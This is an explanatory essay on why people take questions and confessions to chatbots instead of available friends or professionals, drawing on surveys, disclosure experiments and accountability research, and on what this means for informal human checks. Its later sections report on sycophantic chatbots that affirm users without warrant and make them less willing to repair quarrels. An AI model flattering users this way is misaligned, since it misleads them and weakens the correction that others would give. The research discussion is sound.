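# Why people choose machines over available people, and what it means for human oversight

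## What it means to pass over an available person

Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot. When a user typed a sentence on an electric typewriter, the program scanned it for a keyword and printed a reply built around that word. The reply was often a question, like those of a therapist who repeats patients' words to keep them talking. The program was about 200 lines long, according to IEEE Spectrum. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that she started conversing with it one day and, after a few exchanges, "asked me to leave the room."

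The details vary slightly between accounts. In a 1967 paper, which Berry and Ciston (2024) quote alongside the book, the secretary asks permission to try the program. In a recording played on the podcast 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum says he sat her down at the keyboard himself and looked over her shoulder. Berry and Ciston, who study ELIZA's history, wondered for a time whether the women in Weizenbaum's accounts were composites or inventions. They concluded that the secretary did use the program, and added in August 2024 that they were fairly sure of her name.

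To Weizenbaum, the episode showed how readily people read understanding into a machine. It also shows a person sending away someone who could have listened so that she could type to a program that understood nothing. The comparison with chatbot use today is imperfect, because Weizenbaum was her employer and she may not have wanted to tell him anything, with or without ELIZA. Still, people now take questions, confessions and work to far more capable systems when a friend, colleague or professional is within reach, and one reason they give is that the machine will not judge them. Some think this frees people to be honest, others think it removes correction they need, and sceptics of both views think the preference is narrower than it looks. The disagreement also matters for AI oversight, much of which assumes that people will notice one another's mistakes and speak up.

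### Absent, costly or avoided

Someone who types a worry into a chatbot may have nobody to tell, or only somebody who is slow to reach or expensive. Others may have somebody available and willing to listen whom they would rather not face. All three situations appear in the written answers in Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a national survey of Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes. One respondent described a life made very isolated by illness and relied on AI to meet social needs. Another, in the longer list of answers Elon University published, called AI "an entity with no schedule conflicts." A third could "cry to it instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family."

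The isolated respondent had little choice. Someone who turns to a machine because it is available at any time does have a choice, and chooses for convenience. The respondent with the husband could have turned to him but worried about being a bother. An available human is someone who could give the help or hear the disclosure at an acceptable cost and without too long a wait. The boundary is imprecise, but a therapist with a six-month waiting list is hardly available to a person who is panicking tonight.

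The respondent with the husband wanted to avoid a judgment cost, which is what people expect to lose if others think less of them, if they come to owe a favour, or if they become a burden. Another Elon respondent did not tell people about past misdeeds for fear that they would be judgmental. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed Jimmy (a pseudonym), a 27-year-old automotive technician, who said that asking people for help left him embarrassed, "like I owe them a favor." One interviewee in Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* did not want to be "the friend who's always complaining."

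People rarely have just one motive for choosing a machine. Wan and Hwang interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle other people. The interviewees valued its patience and constant availability, but one said she turned to it only when she had no other options, and another had asked people first and disliked their answers. Kelly, 26, wanted an outside view because her female friends would almost always take her side. The group was small and recruited because its members already used AI this way, so the interviews show which motives exist but little about how common each one is.

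Surveys tend to combine different motives for choosing a machine. IT-Online, a technology news site, reported a poll by Cognitive FX of American adults who had used chatbots for mental health concerns. About 35 percent cited fear of judgment, 32 percent cost and 22.5 percent long waits. A company's own poll is weak evidence for the exact proportions, but it shows how a headline count of people who "turn to AI" would group those who feared judgment with those deterred by cost or long waits.

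### A decision rule

A simple inequality helps to keep the motives apart. A person picks the machine when

J + T > H

J is the benefit to the person of avoiding a human's judgment. T is the time and money saved. H is the value of the help lost by not asking a human, which is the value of the human's help minus the value of the machine's. A better machine makes H smaller. For Kelly, who expected only loyalty from her friends, H may have been below zero, and she would have had reason to ask the machine even if nothing about her friends embarrassed her. All these quantities are the person's own estimates when choosing, so any of them may be wrong.

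The rule applies only when a human is available, because otherwise there is no human help to give up. If T alone is larger than H, the person chooses the machine for convenience, regardless of J. Judgment (J) changes the choice only when T < H < J + T, that is, when the person would have gone to a human if doing so involved no embarrassment, debt or sense of being a burden.

Suppose a junior accountant has forgotten how her firm books client deposits, which the colleague at the next desk explained to her last month. She would pay $15 to avoid looking forgetful (J = 15; all numbers here are invented). The colleague is on a call, and waiting for him would cost her $5 of time (T = 5). His answer would be worth $30 to her because he knows the firm's habits, while a chatbot's general answer would be worth $18, a difference of $12 (H = 12). Asking the chatbot saves her $20 in embarrassment and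 time, which is more than the $12 she loses, so she asks it. Without the embarrassment, she would save only $5, so she would wait for her colleague.

Suppose the colleague, leaning over to look at her screen, would have had a one-in-four chance of noticing that she had the wrong client's file open, a mistake that will cost $40 to fix. That chance is worth $10, which raises H to 22 and reverses the answer. But she cannot count it because she does not know about the mistake, and if the client will pay the $40, she might not count it even if she did know. The rule describes how people choose, but they may still choose badly, or someone else may bear the consequences.

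Fear of what the listener will do needs its own term on the left of the inequality, beside J and T. An Elon respondent with bipolar II disorder tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but hides them from a therapist, for fear that the therapist would force a hospital stay. A kinder or less judgmental listener would not remove this fear, because a therapist could force the stay without thinking any less of the patient.

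### Formal and informal checks

The colleague who might have spotted the wrong file is an example of an informal check, a correction that happens because a friend, colleague or professional hears of a plan and reacts, though no rule requires it. Informal checks are also common outside work, as when a man mentions over dinner that he is about to put his savings into his cousin's restaurant and his sister asks who holds the lease.

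In a formal check, a rule requires a person to review or approve a decision or an AI system's output. Designers of AI systems often call this a "human in the loop". For instance, a bank might let software score loan applications but require a loan officer to sign every refusal.

The sister can ask her question only if her brother tells her about the plan. If he has already talked it through with a chatbot and feels settled, he may not bring it up, and nobody will record the missed check. The chatbot might also ask about the lease, but it has no firsthand knowledge of the cousin. Scott Criqui, a human resources executive near Kansas City, described a mild version of this to the Washington Post, in an article republished by Newsday. He had built an AI "personal coach" from a statement of his values and his personality assessments, and he used it to test big decisions. He wondered whether he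 was isolating himself. He said he could go and talk to other people, but "I had to remind myself to do that."

The loan officer's signature looks like a stronger check because the bank will not send the refusal without it, but it doesn't show whether she consulted anyone. An officer who cannot follow the software's reasoning could admit this to a senior colleague, or she could ask a chatbot and admit it to nobody. If she asks the chatbot, only one person has thought about the case. The managers who wrote the rule may have been counting on her to talk to a colleague, without writing that down.

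### How common personal use is

The most widely circulated figure is 27 percent, from the Elon survey, whose questionnaire Washington Post journalists helped to write. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, report that in May 2026 the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American adults who use the internet and matched them down to a sample of 4,031. Of those, 1,000 met the survey's definition of an "AI companion user", which comes to 27 percent after weighting. The figure is therefore a share of internet-using adults, including those who don't use AI, though the Post's article gave it as a share of Americans. The article also described the 1,000, who answered the full questionnaire, as people who "regularly used AI" for emotional and social queries, but 8 percent of them use chatbots only a few times a year.

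The definition is also broad because it includes anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain themselves. Two-thirds of the group had used it for entertainment, while 38 percent had asked for advice on personal matters, 32 percent had discussed their feelings and 20 percent had turned to AI when lonely. That means about 10 percent of internet-using adults had sought personal advice from AI, well below the headline figure.

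Pew Research Center, which polls the whole adult population, got similar results. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half never use a chatbot. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 10 percent of all adults use one for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for companionship, compared with 42 percent for finding information. Pew and Elon worded their questions differently, so the match at 10 percent is partly luck.

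The share of people who turn to AI for emotional support is higher when researchers count only those who already use AI. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, polled 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Among those who used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, at least once a week, 31 percent used them for personal and emotional support. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study of 584 adult users of generative AI, found that 29.3 percent sought emotional support or coping advice, as did 47 percent of users in severe distress. These results are consistent with Pew's, because one adult in ten is roughly one chatbot user in five, and weekly users would be expected to use chatbots more for every purpose. Company records also suggest that a growing minority of use is personal. OpenAI told the Post that "self-expression", which includes casual chat,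 relationship advice and personal reflection, had more than doubled since August 2024, to 9 percent of all ChatGPT messages.

None of these percentages show whether a human was available. Some of Elon's questions come closer. Of the 1,000 respondents, 59 percent would rather talk to friends or family, 11 percent would rather talk to AI, and 27 percent valued both about equally. Yet 39 percent had told AI things that they would not tell other people. That group could include both people with little human contact and people keeping a secret from someone close to them. Talking to AI also does not spare everyone from feeling judged, as 17 percent said they often or sometimes feel that way afterward.

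*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda et al., 2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025, drawn from a commercial panel that does not represent the country. Of these, 638 used AI to deal with mental health concerns on at least one day in a typical week. In the whole sample, 268 people had no close friend to confide in. Even if all 268 were among the weekly AI users, at least 370 of those users, or 58 percent, had a close friend they could have told, before counting partners and relatives. The friend may have been asleep or the wrong person for the problem, and many of the 370 may have told the friend as well.

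## The case that machines let people say what they would otherwise hide

Some people who have a close friend but take their worries to AI might otherwise tell nobody. The case for confiding in machines is that fear of being judged keeps people from answering honestly and asking for help, so without a human audience they ask questions and confess things that they would not have told a friend or doctor.

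The decision rule J + T > H leaves out silence, but it is easy to extend. Let V be the full value of the human's help. Someone with no machine to turn to will ask nobody when

J + T > V

because the embarrassment and the wait cost more than the help is worth. For the junior accountant, embarrassment and waiting came to $20, less than the $30 her colleague's answer was worth, so without a chatbot she would have asked him. Now suppose she has forgotten the same procedure for the third time and would pay $40 to keep that to herself. Without a chatbot she would guess. With one, she gets an answer worth $18, and her colleague loses no question, because she was never going to ask him.

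The argument is strongest for people this embarrassed. It depends on embarrassment being strong enough to change what people say, and some of the clearest evidence of this comes from shops.

### Wine and pizza without the clerk

Until 1989, customers at Systembolaget, Sweden's state alcohol monopoly, ordered at a counter, and a clerk fetched the bottles from a storeroom. Systembolaget then tested self-service in 14 isolated towns with one shop each. It matched the towns into seven pairs and converted one randomly chosen shop in each pair between 1991 and 1995. In *The Effect of Social Interaction on Economic Transactions*, Goldfarb, McDevitt and colleagues (2014) used the sales records to track products with hard-to-pronounce names. They counted a name as hard if Systembolaget's printed menu gave its pronunciation, as it did for 78 percent of French products and 4 percent of Swedish ones.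 In the converted shops, these products' market share rose by 8.4 percent from about a fifth of sales, a gain of less than two percentage points.

Self-service also lets people browse, which might have raised sales of unfamiliar bottles whatever their names. But the effect remained when Goldfarb and colleagues left out French products, and when they adjusted for how widely sales were spread across the range. Hard names made no difference among products that had already been popular, presumably because regular buyers had learned to say them. The sales records cannot show whether customers at the counter feared looking unsophisticated or getting the wrong bottle.

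In January 2009 a pizza restaurant added a basic website to its phone service. Goldfarb and colleagues obtained 160,168 orders from before and after the change and compared online and phone orders from the same households. Items ordered online carried about 14 percent more instructions, such as an extra topping or a topping on only half the pizza, and 3 percent more calories, a difference of about 52 calories per item. The average order had two items, so the difference per order was roughly 100 calories. *How Self-Service Influences Customer Behavior*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, gives that per-order figure.

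Online ordering raised double and triple orders of bacon more than ten times as much as double and triple orders of vegetables. A complicated order may be easier to click than to dictate, but "double bacon" is as easy to say as to click. People also didn't seem to go online to avoid mistakes, since households whose phone orders had needed correcting were no more likely to use the website later. In orders of six or more items, which probably came from groups, the difference between phone and web disappeared. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that this is because the other people in the group were already an audience.

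Goldfarb and colleagues do not conclude that embarrassment explains both cases. The pizza records identify households, not individuals, so the person who phones and the person who clicks may be a parent and a teenager with different tastes. Still, convenience does not easily explain the bacon. If the passing opinion of a stranger on the phone can change what people put on a pizza, fear of judgment ought to matter more when the subject is an illness or a debt. Goldfarb and colleagues cite medical research in which embarrassment led patients to delay seeking help for chest pain and cancer. They also cite a trial in which patients were more willing to report domestic abuse on an electronic questionnaire than in an interview at the doctor's office. The questionnaire passed the disclosure to a professional who could act on it, which is the easiest use of machines to defend.

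### Believing that someone is listening

A website differs from a phone call in many ways besides the missing listener. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) varied only whether participants believed a person was listening. The participants, recruited through Craigslist, all talked to the same animated interviewer on a screen. She asked where they came from, then about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finally about happier topics. She nodded and offered sympathy as they talked.

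The researchers told some participants that software controlled the interviewer. They told the others that she was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing what she said. Regardless of what participants had been told, a person chose her lines from a prepared stock in some sessions, and software chose them in others.

This design tests whether people open up to a machine because of how it behaves or because they think nobody is watching. In the first case, openness should depend on who actually controlled the interviewer. In the second, it should depend only on what the researchers told participants. The interviewer's face and voice were the same for everyone, no other person was in the room, and both groups were told that their anonymity was protected. Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires about how much they had feared the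 interviewer's judgment, how much they tried to look good to others, and how flattering their view of themselves was.

| Average score (higher means more) | Told it was a computer | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.54 | 18.61 |
| Trying to look good to others | 56.29 | 59.76 |
| Flattering view of oneself | 66.72 | 68.59 |

The belief lowered the first two scores, and who was really in control made no difference to either. The third difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Gratch and colleagues report an effect size (d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.75 for fear, but their averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. That is between a small and a medium effect, and close to the 0.37 they report for trying to look good.

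Participants found the software-controlled interviewer harder to use, probably because it made more errors, but they were no more guarded with it. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy even with a far cruder program. One participant who had heard about the operator complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

Nobody measured whether that was true. The scores come from questionnaires, not from what people revealed in the interview. The researchers analysed only 154 of the 239 people they recruited. They dropped sessions in which the operator had learned what the participant believed, sessions in which the software failed, and participants who did not believe what they had been told. Dropping the disbelievers could have made the two groups differ, because a nervous person may be more likely than a relaxed one to believe in a hidden watcher. The effect may also fade.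 Gratch and colleagues mention work by Vardoulakis in which patients gave more flattering answers the longer they dealt with an animated character, while patients using a text system, which is closer to most chatbot conversations, gave less flattering ones.

Gratch and colleagues hope that machine interviewers could help a cancer patient who hides her side effects because her oncologist might reduce her radiation dose. That seems doubtful, because she fears a change in her treatment, much as a patient might fear a forced hospital stay, and the oncologist could still reduce the dose after reading the interview.

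### Advisers and embarrassing problems

Participants in the interview experiment could not choose whom to talk to. Eric So of MIT and Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago asked people to make that choice in three experiments, which Vereckey describes in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as heavy credit card debt. For some, the debt came from unavoidable medical bills, and for others, from frivolous spending. They then said whether they would rather explain the problem to a human adviser or an AI. Most preferred the human, except when the cause was embarrassing.

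The debt is the same in both versions, so the main difference is what the client has to admit. In the decision rule, frivolous spending raises J. In a second experiment, with 744 people, So and his colleagues varied J and H separately. They made the problem more or less embarrassing, and they changed how competent each adviser appeared, using descriptions from independent experts. A highly skilled AI could attract people even when they had little to be ashamed of, and an embarrassing problem, such as being caught overstating one's qualifications, could also tip them towards the AI. Competence and judgment together predicted disclosure better than either did alone, as the rule implies.

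Participants in the third experiment described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own, because people who imagine a debt may not behave like people who have one. They wrote to either a human or an AI, and earned more for disclosing more. Independent reviewers found that those who wrote to a human justified their behaviour 33 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for those who wrote to an AI.

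These experiments also suggest that comparing a chatbot with a good human adviser overstates the value of the human's advice, because she can only work with what the client tells her. *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, by Zaino, quotes So and his colleagues as writing that the risk of being judged "can suppress the very disclosure" that would make expert advice worth having. If a client blames his debts on medical bills when he spent the money on holidays, even an excellent adviser will draw up a plan for the wrong problem. His estimate of V should be the value of her advice on the story he is willing to tell, which may be well below the value of her advice on the true one.

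The advantage depends on the client's trust that no person is on the other side. A client who suspects that a human will eventually read the conversation loses the reason for choosing AI, So told Vereckey. This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor such conversations for signs of danger.

### Mothers who stopped asking the group

Facebook parenting groups give mothers many people to ask, but some mothers avoid them. Sharmin and Afrin (2026), in *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy*, surveyed 109 mothers and pregnant women online, most of them South Asian. They asked whether respondents avoided posting in these groups for fear of "mom-shaming" and preferred AI tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini instead. Forty-five (41.3 percent) said yes, 25 said maybe and 39 said no. The question combined fear of shaming with a preference for AI, so a mother who feared shaming but did not prefer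 AI had no clear way to answer. Sharmin and Afrin also recruited mainly through Facebook groups, which would miss mothers who had left Facebook.

Mothers who lived in their home country or outside nuclear families were more likely to say yes. Of the 67 who lived in their home country, 35 said yes, compared with 10 of the 42 who lived abroad. Of the 42 outside nuclear families, most of whom lived in joint households with relatives, 26 said yes, compared with 19 of the 67 in nuclear families. Relatives and neighbours may belong to the same Facebook groups, and a mother who lives among them has more to lose if they see her post. The sample is small and the two patterns probably overlap, but both fit the idea that people fear the opinions of those they will meet again.

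Only 20 respondents answered the open questions. One sometimes shouted at her children and wanted to know how to stop, but she did not ask the group because its members would call her a "horrible person, horrible mother". Another wrote that "Known persons will know my problem and judge me later." A third pointed out that group administrators can still see who wrote an anonymous post. One mother wrote that "many comment and negativity can easily break me." Hiding her name would not have been enough, because she was afraid of reading the replies.

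These answers are good evidence that people leave some questions unasked in public. They are weaker evidence about whether the mothers passed over anyone close to them, because posting in a Facebook group means asking a crowd. According to Sharmin and Afrin, mothers had turned to the groups partly to avoid the judgment of friends and family. The mother who shouts at her children may have asked a sister or a doctor, but the survey results don't show whether she did.

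### Is it the computer or the missing listener?

Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 studies from 1969 to 1994, containing 100 measures of disclosure, and found that people revealed more on a computer form than by other means. Gratch and colleagues add that the difference was especially large for information that was illegal, unethical or stigmatised. Weisband and Kiesler noted that the effect was smaller in the more recent studies, though it had not disappeared, and they attributed the decline partly to changes in computer interfaces.

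Later reviews found smaller effects. *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys* (2014), by Dodou and de Winter, combined 51 studies with 16,700 participants. Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, barely differed between paper and computer, with an effect size of 0.00 or −0.01 depending on the averaging method. The older studies tended to be smaller, so some of the large early effects may have been due to chance. Another review, *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, found an effect of 0.01 across tests of social desirability, personality and mental illness.

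The results differ when researchers ask about particular acts. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) combined 460 comparisons covering about 125,000 people who answered questions about drugs, sex, crime or abuse, either on paper or on a computer. People admitted more on the computer, with an odds ratio of 1.19 (a ratio of 1 would mean no difference). If 10 percent of people admitted something on paper, about 12 percent would admit it on a computer. The difference was larger for more sensitive matters, such as heroin use, than for drinking or smoking. The differences for crime and for having been a victim were each too small to rule out chance.

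These findings conflict less than they seem to. A social desirability scale measures a general habit of claiming virtues, and a person might keep that habit while being franker about a specific fact, such as an arrest. The comparison with paper matters more, because someone filling in a paper questionnaire has no listener either. If fear of a listener is what holds people back, paper should already have removed most of it. The near-zero results therefore count against the idea that computers are especially good at drawing out secrets, but they are little evidence against the claim that people hide things from other people.

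Studies that remove another person from the setting support that claim better. Gnambs and Kaspar cite a review by Tourangeau and Yan in which people reported about 1.3 times as much illegal drug use when they filled in the answers themselves as when an interviewer questioned them. In Gnambs and Kaspar's own analysis, the advantage of computers over paper was much larger when people answered alone (a predicted ratio of 1.61) than when they sat among other respondents (1.18). A randomised experiment, *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires*, separated anonymity from the medium and found that each made a difference. Participants who answered anonymously on the web were the least inclined to give answers that made them look good, and those who signed a paper form were the most inclined.

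Unlike either kind of form, a chatbot answers. That is a large advantage for the mother who wants to stop shouting, since a questionnaire could only have recorded her problem. But a reply may also bring back some of the feeling of having an audience. Gratch and colleagues warn that people may try to impress an animated character much as they would a person, and some of Elon University's respondents felt judged after talking to AI. Results from forms therefore probably overstate how free people feel with a chatbot.

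### Fewer excuses

People who admit more are not necessarily answering more truthfully, but several studies that checked answers against records or tests are encouraging. In one, described by Gnambs and Kaspar, Kreuter and colleagues compared students' accounts of their grades with university records and found that students hid fewer bad grades in a web survey than on the phone. In another, van Griensven and colleagues tested for drugs and found that answers on a computer were more accurate than answers on paper. But Lelkes and colleagues found that anonymity led people to report more undesirable behaviour and to report it less accurately. People who know that nobody can hold them to an answer may also take less care over it.

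That affects how to read the gap between 33 and 15 percent in justifications. The reviewers for So and his colleagues also scored how directly people admitted the cause of their embarrassment and how much detail they gave. If people were more direct and detailed with the AI, the missing justifications would look like excuses they no longer needed. Vereckey gives a figure only for the justifications, and it fits a less flattering interpretation equally well.

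Suppose a man owes $9,000 on his credit card for camera equipment. He tells an AI that he bought cameras he didn't need. He tells a human adviser the same thing, but adds that his firm had just passed him over for promotion and he felt he deserved something. The adviser may hear this as an excuse, and the man may have meant it as one, but he has also identified what could set off the next spree. As So himself told Vereckey, finding the root cause of a problem is often the key to preventing it from recurring. Having to explain himself may even have made the man think of the promotion, a possibility that researchers who study accountability take seriously.

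In the interview experiment, believing that nobody was listening made participants less anxious to look good to others, but it did not measurably change how flatteringly they saw themselves. Gratch and colleagues had expected this, because feeling anonymous should increase honesty with others but "not necessarily honesty with oneself." If this applies to the man with the cameras, he would tell the AI more readily what he had bought, but might understand no better why he bought it. Comparing his story with his card statements would test whether he was honest about his purchases. Testing whether he understood them better would take longer, because someone would have to check whether he was still buying cameras a year later.

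## The case that other people's reactions do necessary work

The man with the cameras mentioned his lost promotion because he was explaining himself to someone who might think less of him. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that people need this kind of discomfort. Her commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026), ran in *Science* alongside *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that flattering chatbots made people less willing to make up after quarrels.

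Social friction is the disagreement, misunderstanding, effort and disapproval that come with dealing with other people. Perry regards it as the opposite of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm users' views or actions when that is not warranted.

### What the discomfort is for

Perry starts from the fact that people are imperfectly attuned to one another, according to the Miami Herald's *AI flattery undermining our ability to handle criticism, study finds*. Suppose a woman tells a funny story about her friend's divorce at a birthday dinner, and the friend goes quiet. The silence is unpleasant, and it is the woman's first sign that she may have done something wrong. To find out what, she has to imagine how the story sounded to her friend. They will meet again, so she will also have to answer for telling it, and she may think before she speaks next time. Perry argues that accountability,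 perspective-taking and moral growth all depend on such signals. If the woman describes the dinner to a chatbot instead, it has only her account, which presents the story as funny.

In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry said, "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it." She added that people who get distorted feedback become worse at dealing with others. She worries most about young and isolated people, who presumably have fewer chances for someone else to correct them.

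According to Michael's *Friction is Infrastructure* (2026), Perry also draws on psychotherapy, where patients can make progress by working through a breakdown in their relationship with the therapist, and on studies of how children learn morality through disagreement. The newsletter is AI-written and gets Perry's first name wrong, so other details may be wrong too.

Perry argues that the friend's silence may get the woman to apologise in the short term, and that many such silences may make her a more considerate person in the long term. The long-term claim is harder to test. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that the damage could build up through "norm leakage", in which people who get used to giving orders to a compliant machine without consequences may carry the habit into conversations with people. They offer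 this as a hypothesis, and the experimental evidence they cite concerns short-term effects.

Sherry Turkle, a colleague of Weizenbaum's at MIT, made a similar argument before chatbots could hold much of a conversation. In *Alone Together* (2011), she described people who preferred texting to calling because they could edit what they said. In *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015), she argued that people learn empathy by talking face to face, pauses and mistakes included, and that phones make such talk easy to avoid. She also warned that people would bond with machines that seemed alive "enough", and *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* takes up this point. Texting differs from talking to a chatbot, though, because a text message still reaches a person who may be annoyed by it.

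### Answering to someone

Psychologists have tested whether people think differently when they expect to justify themselves, which is one part of this mechanism. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people about capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised some participants complete confidentiality. They told the others they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation, and described this person as liberal, as conservative or not at all.

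Some participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and others afterwards. Two coders scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. Someone who called capital punishment barbaric and said nothing more scored 1. Someone who thought some crimes deserved death but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Whom participants expected to face | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards |
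|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants' thinking was most complex when they did not know the listener's views and had not yet committed themselves. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism: people who cannot tell which objections are coming try to think of them all. The gain was modest, as the average score of 2.05 is only about halfway between seeing one side of an issue and seeing two. Complex thinking can also be wrong, although in earlier experiments by Tetlock it came with less overconfidence and less reliance on first impressions.

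Participants who knew the listener's views shifted their own towards them. On a seven-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, those who expected to face nobody averaged 4.80, those who expected a liberal about 5.5, and those who expected a conservative about 4.4. The shift occurred only when participants wrote down their thoughts first. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who concluded that participants had been trying to see the issue as the listener would. Some of this conformity may therefore have been the perspective-taking that Perry values.

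Once participants had taken a position, expecting to justify it made their thinking simpler, and they spent their effort on reasons they were right. Those who did not expect to justify their position to anyone showed no such change, so commitment alone was not enough to make people defensive.

These results cast doubt on the idea that discomfort itself teaches people something. Participants who expected to justify themselves were more nervous and embarrassed than the others, regardless of who the listener was or when they wrote, but only one of those six groups thought in a more complex way. Participants who expected to justify themselves also enjoyed the experiment more, which suggests that being answerable to someone can be both unpleasant and absorbing.

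The man with the cameras has already spent the money, so he resembles the participants who had taken a position. An adviser's questions might lead him to defend the purchase, which would fit the finding that people offered more justifications to a human than to an AI. But *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* reports an experiment in which people who expected someone to evaluate them took a less flattering view of themselves, because they paid more attention to their weaknesses. The results may differ because people can still change their opinion of themselves, whereas he has already bought the cameras. If so, he would have gained more from talking to the adviser before buying them.

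Even before a decision, an audience often doesn't help. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability can weaken or strengthen biases (Hall, 2015). In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock said that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." For accountability to help, he said, people must respect the audience, not know its views, and not feel pressed to defend what they have already said or done. If they think the audience has no right to influence them, they may assert their views more strongly or stop trying.

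### A listener who is expected to agree

A chatbot that people expect to agree with them is an audience whose views they know. Participants in the experiment could please a liberal by moving towards liberal views, but users of an agreeable chatbot don't have to change their views at all. They have no reason to look for objections, so they will probably think about as one-sidedly as they would alone. They may also come away believing that someone has checked their reasoning.

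Nobody ran Tetlock's experiment with a chatbot as the listener, but one of its results comes close to that case. Among participants who expected to face a liberal, those who took liberal positions showed less complex thinking than those who were more conservative. The correlation was weak (0.24), and most of the participants leaned liberal to begin with.

The same reasoning applies to friends. Kelly expected her friends to take her side, so in this respect they were no better than a flattering chatbot. In *AI for breakup texts*, the journalist Roland Moore-Colyer writes that other people have told him they find AI more neutral than their friends. They may be right that their friends are biased but wrong to think AI is less so. By Tetlock's account, the best listener is someone the speaker respects but cannot predict, perhaps a new colleague or a doctor. A user could also ask a chatbot to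 find flaws in a plan, which would make its reply harder to predict, but the user could still close the window without answering.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made a related point in a July 2026 letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*: "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis Says, *CONSEQUENCES OF A.I. SYCOPHANCY*, 2026). Meng was responding to Cheng and colleagues, not to Perry. Cheng and colleagues had compared chatbots with people judging a stranger's conflict. Meng also warned that less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic.

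Cheng and colleagues replied that outsiders with no stake were a reasonable comparison, because many users treat AI as a neutral source. They conceded that people close to the user might respond differently, and in their published response they called it "an open question" whether those people would differ from AI more or less than strangers do. This leaves the case for friction incomplete, because the people users pass over are often friends and relatives.

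### Whether the check ever hears of the problem

The woman at the birthday dinner stood to learn mostly about herself. When a man puts his savings into his cousin's restaurant, his wife and children may also need somebody to object. An informal check, such as his sister asking about the lease, works only if someone hears of the plan, sees the problem and speaks up.

Harsh listeners are more likely to object to a bad plan but less likely to hear about it. In an invented example, a man has 100 bad plans and drops any that his sister objects to. If she is stern, he tells her about only 10 and she objects to 9. If she is gentler, he tells her about 60 and she objects to half, so she stops 30. If he then takes half of those 60 plans to an agreeable chatbot instead, the gentler sister stops only 15. The same change with the stern sister would lose at most 5 objections, because he was already hiding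 most of his plans from her. A chatbot therefore weakens oversight most when it draws people away from listeners they already trusted.

Research on teams supports a milder version of this argument. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) cites work showing that teams perform better when members feel safe to disagree openly, and that conflict about the task can be productive under the right conditions. In *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of how colleagues support one another, one participant recalled that his first conversation with his manager was difficult but later ones became more comfortable. Participants worried that if AI smoothed over such difficulties, colleagues would not learn how to support each other. An AI system that drafted the man's request might have spared him the awkwardness, but the manager would have had less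 chance to learn what he needed.

Hearing about a problem is still not enough when people know what the listener wants. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and that they could also favour information acceptable to the people they answered to. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe a similar risk for intelligence analysts, who may become sycophants afraid to report bad news if their jobs depend entirely on politicians' approval.

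### When the disapproval is wrong

A gay teenager whose family considers homosexuality a sin meets a lot of social friction. He learns that his family disapproves, but not whether he has done anything wrong, and he may also learn to hide. Perry treats discomfort as a sign that a person may be mistaken, but people also feel it when they break a bad rule. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, point out that societies that now prohibit slavery and torture once accepted both, and that young people keep developing views that challenge their elders'. Someone who objected to slavery in those societies would have met more friction than someone who kept quiet.

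People also give way to others for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Conforming to AI vs. humans* notes that people conform partly to secure their place in a group, so someone who changes their mind after criticism may do so only because the critic matters to them. If people lean towards what an audience will accept, they may also adopt its prejudices. Hall's review lists more age stereotyping among the harms linked to accountability, along with worse effects on employees who have abusive supervisors.

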